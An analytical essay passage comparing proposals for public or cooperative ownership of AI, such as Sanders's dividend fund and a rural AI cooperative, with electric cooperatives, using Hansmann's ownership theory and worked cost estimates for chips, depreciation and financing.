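Sanders mainly argues that AI companies built their models, mostly without permission or payment, from books, art, code and conversations that the public created. He concludes that the public should own part of the result, much as Alaska's residents receive yearly dividends from a fund built on oil. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources the government already owned, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. It also warns that a government with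 a large stake in AI companies would stop being a neutral regulator.

The second objection is harder to answer. A fund that pays voters when AI companies prosper gives politicians a reason to go easy on those companies. The conflict exists even without Sanders's plan, because the Trump administration already has stakes in 20 companies by Cato's count, which others dispute. A regulator with no role in the fund would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the same elected officials would probably oversee both.

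Gioino compares Sanders's plan with electrification, recalling the power companies' neglect of rural areas, their spite lines and their lawsuits against the Tennessee Valley Authority. The comparison fairly explains why people lost patience with private companies, but it combines two remedies, the federally owned Authority and the customer-owned cooperatives. The plan is closer to the Authority, because Americans would influence the companies only by voting for the officials who controlled the shares. It would not give anyone cheaper or better access to AI.

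Public ownership did not protect everyone in Tennessee, either. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Norris Dam displaced more than 15,000 people. Landowners received some compensation, but tenant farmers and sharecroppers got none.

### Voting or leaving with a copy

| Project | Share of profits | Access | Vote on how it is built or used | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ-COOP | None | Anyone, for a fee beyond the free credits | Members, but not most users | Operating |
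| Apertus | None | Anyone may copy it | None for users | Operating |
| EuroHPC | None | Users whom officials approve | None for users | Operating |
| Empire AI | None | Researchers at member institutions | Member institutions | Operating |
| CalCompute | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Planned |
| Data cooperatives | Varies | Varies | Members, on use of the data | A few small ones |
| Rural AI cooperative | In proportion to use | Members | One vote per member | Proposed |
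| Scholz and Tortorici's mixed ownership | Unspecified | Unspecified | Shared, in unspecified proportions | Proposed |
| Sanders's fund | Equal payments, eventually | None | Indirect, through the federal government | Proposed |

The value of a vote depends partly on how easily people can leave. Anyone who dislikes a new version of Apertus can keep running the old one or change it, as Ticino's contractor did, without asking the developers. A READ-COOP member who dislikes a price increase cannot take a trained model elsewhere, so a vote on the cooperative's policies is worth more to them. Members of an electric cooperative are in a similar position because they cannot move the power lines. But a copy of a model is of little use without a suitable computer and some technical skill. A household without these would depend on whoever ran the model, and would need either a vote in that organization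 or another provider to switch to.

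## Where electricity and AI differ

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, tried to explain in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why customers own some businesses while investors own most others. A business can overcharge or mislead customers who don't own it. Customers who do own it avoid much of that risk, but they have to supervise the managers and agree with one another about what the business should do. A later restatement of the theory, Hansmann's *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), holds that the best owners are the group that keeps this total lowest:

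total cost = the owners' cost of running the business together + every group's cost of dealing with it

Customer ownership benefits customers when the supplier has monopoly power and they want much the same thing, so they can easily make decisions together. Suppose a monopoly would overcharge each household by $200 a year, and owning it jointly would cost each household $60 a year in time and badly supervised spending. Each household would then gain $140 a year from joint ownership. If competition kept the overcharge to $30, joint ownership would cost each household $30 a year more than it saved.

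Rural electricity fits the theory well. Meade's *Ownership vs. Regulation in Electricity Reform* summarizes Hansmann's explanation that rural customers have little to disagree about because they get a nearly identical service, resemble one another and seldom move. Lenders were also willing to finance most of the cost of the lines, so members had to put up little of their own money. City customers move more often and differ more, which in Hansmann's view is why local governments tend to own city utilities instead.

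A weakness of the theory is that Hansmann infers the costs of each kind of ownership from the kinds that survive, which works only if law and taxes don't strongly favor one of them. Electric cooperatives had federal loans, a tax exemption and usually a protected territory, so their survival is weaker evidence of their efficiency than it would be in an open market. Hansmann also counts people as owners even if they hardly ever vote. This is partly reasonable, because a cooperative with 5% turnout still has no shareholders pressing for higher rates. But Cobb's cooperative had no such shareholders either, and the money went out through an affiliate.

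The table compares local power lines with two kinds of AI work on Hansmann's two conditions and some other factors that matter for ownership.

| | Local power lines | Running an existing AI model | Training a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Usually one supplier in each territory | Many suppliers worldwide | A few developers worldwide |
| What customers want | Steady power at a low price | Similar things for a narrow job, different things for a general chatbot | Many conflicting things |
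| How a customer leaves | By moving house | In minutes for casual use, much more slowly for an organization | By using a rival's model, if it is good enough |
| Dependence on suppliers | Several ways to get power | A few chip makers and model developers | A few chip makers |
| Can others copy the product? | No | Yes, if the weights are open | Yes, if the developer releases the weights |
| Life of the main equipment | Decades | About five or six years | About five or six years |

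### Switching instead of voting

A household that dislikes its electric cooperative has to help elect new directors or move, while someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another in a few minutes and has little reason to attend an annual meeting. Competition therefore gives chatbot users some of the influence that voting is supposed to give cooperative members, without requiring a minimum number of them to take part.

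Hansmann uses stock exchanges to show how competition can end customer ownership. Brokers used to own the exchanges where they traded. Traders want to be where other traders are, so a large exchange had considerable power over them. New technology then gave them other places to trade, and major exchanges converted to investor ownership. An AI cooperative founded out of fear of a monopoly could lose its purpose in the same way if the monopoly never arrived.

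Leaving a supplier is harder for a customer that has built its work around it, a problem Hansmann calls lock-in. Bank of America created the VISA credit card and licensed it to other banks. Those banks, and others thinking of joining, came to worry that Bank of America could take advantage of them once they depended on it. Their reluctance limited VISA's growth, so Bank of America sold the system to the hundreds of banks that used it. A clinic that has connected its patient records to one AI service and trained its staff on it is in a somewhat similar position. An AI cooperative therefore makes more sense for clinics, schools and small firms than for people who ask a chatbot for recipes.

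Switching providers also doesn't protect customers from faults they cannot see. Early in the twentieth century, farmers had no good way to check what was in a bag of fertilizer or hybrid seed, and some sellers took advantage. Farmers responded by forming cooperatives to make and sell these products. Similarly, AI users can't easily tell whether a provider has kept their questions, replaced the model with a cheaper one or tilted its answers toward an advertiser. This difficulty is a stronger reason for customers to own AI than high prices are.

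But the fertilizer cooperatives lost their advantage once federal disclosure rules helped make quality easy to verify, and investor-owned firms took the business back. Rules on data and independent tests of models might likewise protect AI users without a change of ownership. Ownership alone would not be enough, since someone competent still has to do the checking. The members of Pedernales owned their cooperative but went ten years without finding the padded legal bills.

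Competition among the leading developers could also fade. If one of them pulled far ahead, its customers would face the monopoly problem that, in Hansmann's theory, justifies customer ownership, but by then it would be extremely expensive to build a rival.

### Agreeing on what the service should do

Members of an electric cooperative argue about coal, rates and directors' pay, but they all receive the same electricity. Members of an AI cooperative could disagree about the product itself. Some would want the model to answer a teenager's questions about sex or drugs, and others would want it to refuse. A teacher might want it to withhold answers that a business owner would expect immediately.

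Hansmann thinks such differences make shared ownership much harder. Meetings take longer, and a majority can make decisions that benefit its members and hurt everyone else. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risks, because growers of the same crop want nearly the same thing from every decision. Similarly, in Söderberg's (2017) mathematical model of a monopoly utility, an investor-owned utility does more good overall than a customer-owned one if customers' preferences about quality differ enough, even though it charges higher prices.

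Local governments show the same pattern. The United States has about 90,000 governments, and more than half of them provide a single service, such as water or firefighting. Most of the others provide a broad range of services. Clarke and Hansmann (2023), in *Between Public and Private Enterprise*, point out that almost none provide two, three or four, although the law would allow it. They argue that this is because voters in a water district have only water to decide about, while city voters do not decide on each service separately and so settle for choosing administrators who seem competent and honest.

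A cooperative that transcribes old handwriting, as READ-COOP does, is like the water district, because its members want accurate transcripts at a low price. A cooperative running a general chatbot would be more like the city, because its members would use the chatbot for homework, contracts, medical questions and companionship. They could elect a competent board, but the board would learn very little from their votes about how the model should answer any particular question.

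A cooperative could avoid many of these arguments by voting only on shared matters, such as prices, privacy and how much computing to buy. Each member could then choose a model and its settings. Open-weight models make this practical, since one cluster can run several. But members would give up one of the attractions of community ownership, which is deciding together how AI should behave.

Söderberg's model also helps identify where a cooperative might be useful. Customer ownership appears where customers value quality too little for investors to profit, but enough to gain by supplying themselves. Data from New Zealand's electricity distributors support the model, and it roughly describes American farms in the 1930s. General-purpose AI does not meet this condition, because companies already sell chatbots to anyone with an internet connection. AI for a small language, a local archive or a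 farming problem specific to one region might meet it.

### Copies and suppliers

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, which nobody can do with electricity. That protects users, but it is a problem for whoever pays for the training.

If a cooperative trained a model and published the weights, non-members would get the same benefit as members without paying for it. Clarke and Hansmann describe a similar problem with sidewalks. If most homeowners on a street voluntarily paid for one, their neighbors could walk on it free. A local government solves this by making everyone on the street pay, which a cooperative cannot do, and so "there are no sidewalk cooperatives." Among existing AI projects, READ-COOP avoids the problem by keeping its models closed, and Apertus avoids it through taxpayer funding.

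Free copies do not remove all the costs, either. Garrido-Merchán notes that someone still has to store a shared dataset or model, document it and defend its license, and lists free-riding among the main dangers for community-run AI. A cooperative that only runs other people's models avoids most of this work, but it is then free-riding itself, and its members have no say over whether the next version is released.

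An electric cooperative usually has more alternatives to a bad supply arrangement than an AI cooperative would. In the 1930s, a group that could not get cheap wholesale power could sometimes borrow to build a diesel station, and La Plata was able to leave Tri-State by paying an exit charge. No community can build its own factory for advanced chips. An AI cooperative would have no decades-long contract with a chip maker, but it might have no other supplier to turn to if the price doubled.

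### People outside the membership

Hansmann's calculation includes only a business's customers, workers, lenders and other suppliers, not people who are harmed by the business but have no dealings with it. The electricity industry has always harmed such people, including anyone downwind of a cooperative's coal plant. Those harms come mostly from a small number of large sites, which regulators can inspect.

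Any user of an AI model can harm people on another continent. A member could use the cooperative's model to write convincing fraudulent messages or to search for weaknesses in a hospital's computers. Members might choose looser safeguards because they would benefit from a model that refuses fewer requests, while strangers would bear most of the risk. Even if every member had an equal vote, that decision would be democratic only in a narrow sense, because the victims could not vote.

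A cooperative can cut off a member who misuses its server, much as it can disconnect an electricity customer, but it cannot stop someone from running a copy of the model at home. Giving outsiders seats on the board might improve the cooperative's decisions about its own server, but protecting the public would require laws that apply to every provider, whoever owns it.

### Chips that last five years

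The cost of a modest computing cluster looks manageable at first glance. If a cooperative with 20,000 members borrowed $5 million for one, the debt would be $250 per member. According to NRECA figures, mostly from 2015, cooperatives have about $4,219 worth of local lines and equipment per customer, so the cluster would add only about 6%.

A cooperative would soon have to replace its AI equipment. If it repays the equipment loan in equal yearly amounts at 5% interest, the cost to each member depends heavily on how many years the equipment lasts.

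| Useful life | Yearly cost per member |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $92 |
| 5 years | $58 |
| 6 years | $49 |
| 9 years | $35 |
| 30 years | $16 |

Large technology companies now assume their servers will last five or six years, according to the accounting analyst Steve Cooper (2026) in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. They used to assume three or four. Amazon cut the figure for some of its equipment from six years to five in early 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. The thirty-year life of a power line is also an assumption, but a conservative one, because the lender allowed up to 35 years for repayment.

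The investor Michael Burry argues that companies are exaggerating how long their chips will last to make profits look better, and estimates that they will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded. Useful life is how long a particular company expects to keep its equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different figures, and one that guesses too high eventually has to report a loss. A cooperative has no share price to protect, but a wrong guess would still be unfair to some of its members. If it set its charges as though the chips would last six years but replaced them after three, members who left early would have paid too little, and those who stayed would have to make up the difference.

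The chips themselves rarely wear out that fast. Researchers running 1,056 data-center chips on one American academic cluster had to replace only six, over 146 days for some chips and 895 days for the rest. Zeoli reports these figures in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) and also found that large cloud companies retired several older models after seven to nine years, although the chips still worked. On that evidence, a cooperative could keep its cluster for nine years and bring the cost down to $35 a member.

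An AI chip may still work after a cooperative's members have stopped wanting to use it. Rajgopal, in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), distinguishes a chip that has stopped working from one that has become obsolete because new chips do the same work more cheaply. Power lines are much less likely to become obsolete, because an old line delivers the same electricity as a new one and no competitor can build a better line next to it.

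Zeoli adds that a chip earns most of its money early. Suppose the use of the cluster is worth $2 million in its first year and a quarter less each year after that. That would cover the yearly payment of $1.15 million for two years, then fall short for the next three, so the cooperative would have to save its early surplus for the later payments. Electric cooperatives usually repay capital credits after about 20 years, which would also fit badly, because members would still be waiting for money spent on chips that the cooperative had since replaced three times.

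The cluster would also be small by the standards of AI training. At $40,000 a chip, the price Rajgopal uses in an illustration, $5 million would buy 125 chips, with nothing left for the building or the network between them. The final training of Apertus took roughly 8.8 million chip-hours. On 125 chips of the same speed it would take:

8.8 million chip-hours ÷ (125 chips × 8,760 hours a year) = about 8 years

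By then the chips would be past the age when most companies expect to replace them, and the model would be out of date. Newer chips would shorten the time, but a single cooperative of this size should still plan to run models rather than train them.

### One year of Alphabet's spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend up to $205 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, Fortune reported in October. That is about $4,900 for each of the 42 million people electric cooperatives serve. It is also about 96% of the combined assets the cooperatives had accumulated since the 1930s, which NRECA put at just over $213 billion using 2021 data. Those assets have probably grown since then, which would make the share somewhat smaller.

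Electric cooperatives' power suppliers expect capital spending of $88 billion over the next ten years, more than double their forecast of three years ago, according to NRECA's current fact sheet. The ten-year total is less than half of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 alone.

In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its business brought in, as Rijo reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). It also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt. A cooperative can borrow, but it cannot sell voting stock to outside investors and remain a cooperative. All electric cooperatives together had about $75 billion of equity in 2021, an amount Alphabet would spend in less than five months at its third-quarter rate.

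These figures overstate what a cooperative would need to develop a leading model, because Alphabet's computers also run its search engine, video and cloud services for customers worldwide. The comparison is most useful for showing how much a competitor can afford to lose. Alphabet can absorb the loss if a data center turns out to be a mistake, while a cooperative that made a proportionate mistake would have to recover the money from its members' bills.

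### Cheaper models, larger groups and public credit

Supporters of cooperative AI have a good answer to some of this, which is that a community can download an open-weight model and pay only to run it, instead of training its own. If electricity and a small staff add $650,000 a year to the loan payment on the $5 million cluster, the total is about $1.8 million a year. That is $90 per member, compared with $240 a year for a commercial service that costs $20 a month.

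The cooperative's service is cheaper only if enough members use it:

$1.8 million ÷ $240 = 7,500 users, or about 38% of members

With fewer users than that, buying each one a subscription would cost less. Nearly everyone on an electric line uses electricity, but many members would have no interest in the cooperative's AI or be satisfied with a free chatbot. Charging all 20,000 members would solve the financial problem, but members who didn't want the service would have to pay for it, and this kind of conflict makes joint ownership difficult.

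Quality matters as well as price. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That delay hardly matters for summarizing a letter or searching a manual, but it matters more for difficult programming or research, where users may pay extra for the best model. The delay is also longer on cheap equipment. The largest model in the South Carolina proposal for a small rural server, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, came out in December 2024. A 125-chip cluster would cost many times as much, but it could run much larger and newer models and would be considerably more competitive.

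Cooperatives could also buy chips together. They already pool their borrowing through a finance cooperative they own, which has $34 billion in assets according to NRECA's *Electric Co-ops Support Nearly 623,000 Jobs*. If they raised $250 for each of their roughly 23 million connections, the same amount each member contributes in the example, they would have $5.75 billion. That would buy about 144,000 chips at $40,000 each, enough to repeat the final training of Apertus in under three days if all the chips could work on it efficiently. A national federation could afford to train its own models, though Alphabet spent $5.75 billion about every ten days in the third quarter.

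If the federation instead spent a tenth of Alphabet's 2026 plan, or $20.5 billion, each connection would owe about $206 a year for five years, before salaries, electricity and research. That is a little less than one commercial subscription, but it assumes that every cooperative in the country joins and that their members keep paying even if a rival's model is better. Cooperatives could require members to keep paying through long contracts like those that secured the loans for their coal plants. But these contracts would bind members to a technology that changes much faster than coal plants did, and the dispute over Tri-State shows how hard it can be to set an exit fee afterward.

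A federation would also add layers of voting. Hansmann's example of VISA, which thousands of banks eventually owned together, suggests that this can work when the members are businesses with similar needs. Households would want much more varied things from a general AI model, and each household's vote would pass through at least two boards before reaching the people training the model.

Public credit is the argument with the best historical precedent, because cheap federal loans helped make rural lines affordable, but it works much less well for chips. The next table shows the yearly cost of the same $250 per member at 6%, at the 2.88% that some early REA borrowers reportedly paid, and with no interest.

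| Interest rate | Equipment that lasts 30 years | Equipment that lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $18 | $59 |
| 2.88% | $13 | $54 |
| 0% | $8 | $50 |

Lowering the interest rate from 6% to 2.88% cuts the yearly cost of the long-lived equipment by 31%, but the yearly cost of the chips by only 8%. Most of each payment on a five-year loan repays principal, so even an interest-free loan would cut the yearly cost by only 16% compared with a 6% loan. To make chips as affordable as the REA made power lines, a government would have to provide much of the money as grants instead of loans.

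The federal government could probably fund a program of moderate size. The USDA (2026) reports that it put $10.4 billion into rural electric systems between January 2025 and May 2026, and the cooperatives' shared cluster would cost $5.75 billion. But a rural power line could serve a family for decades after the government helped pay for it, while the cluster would need replacing about every five years. Each replacement would buy more computing for the same money, but Congress would have to approve the funding each time.
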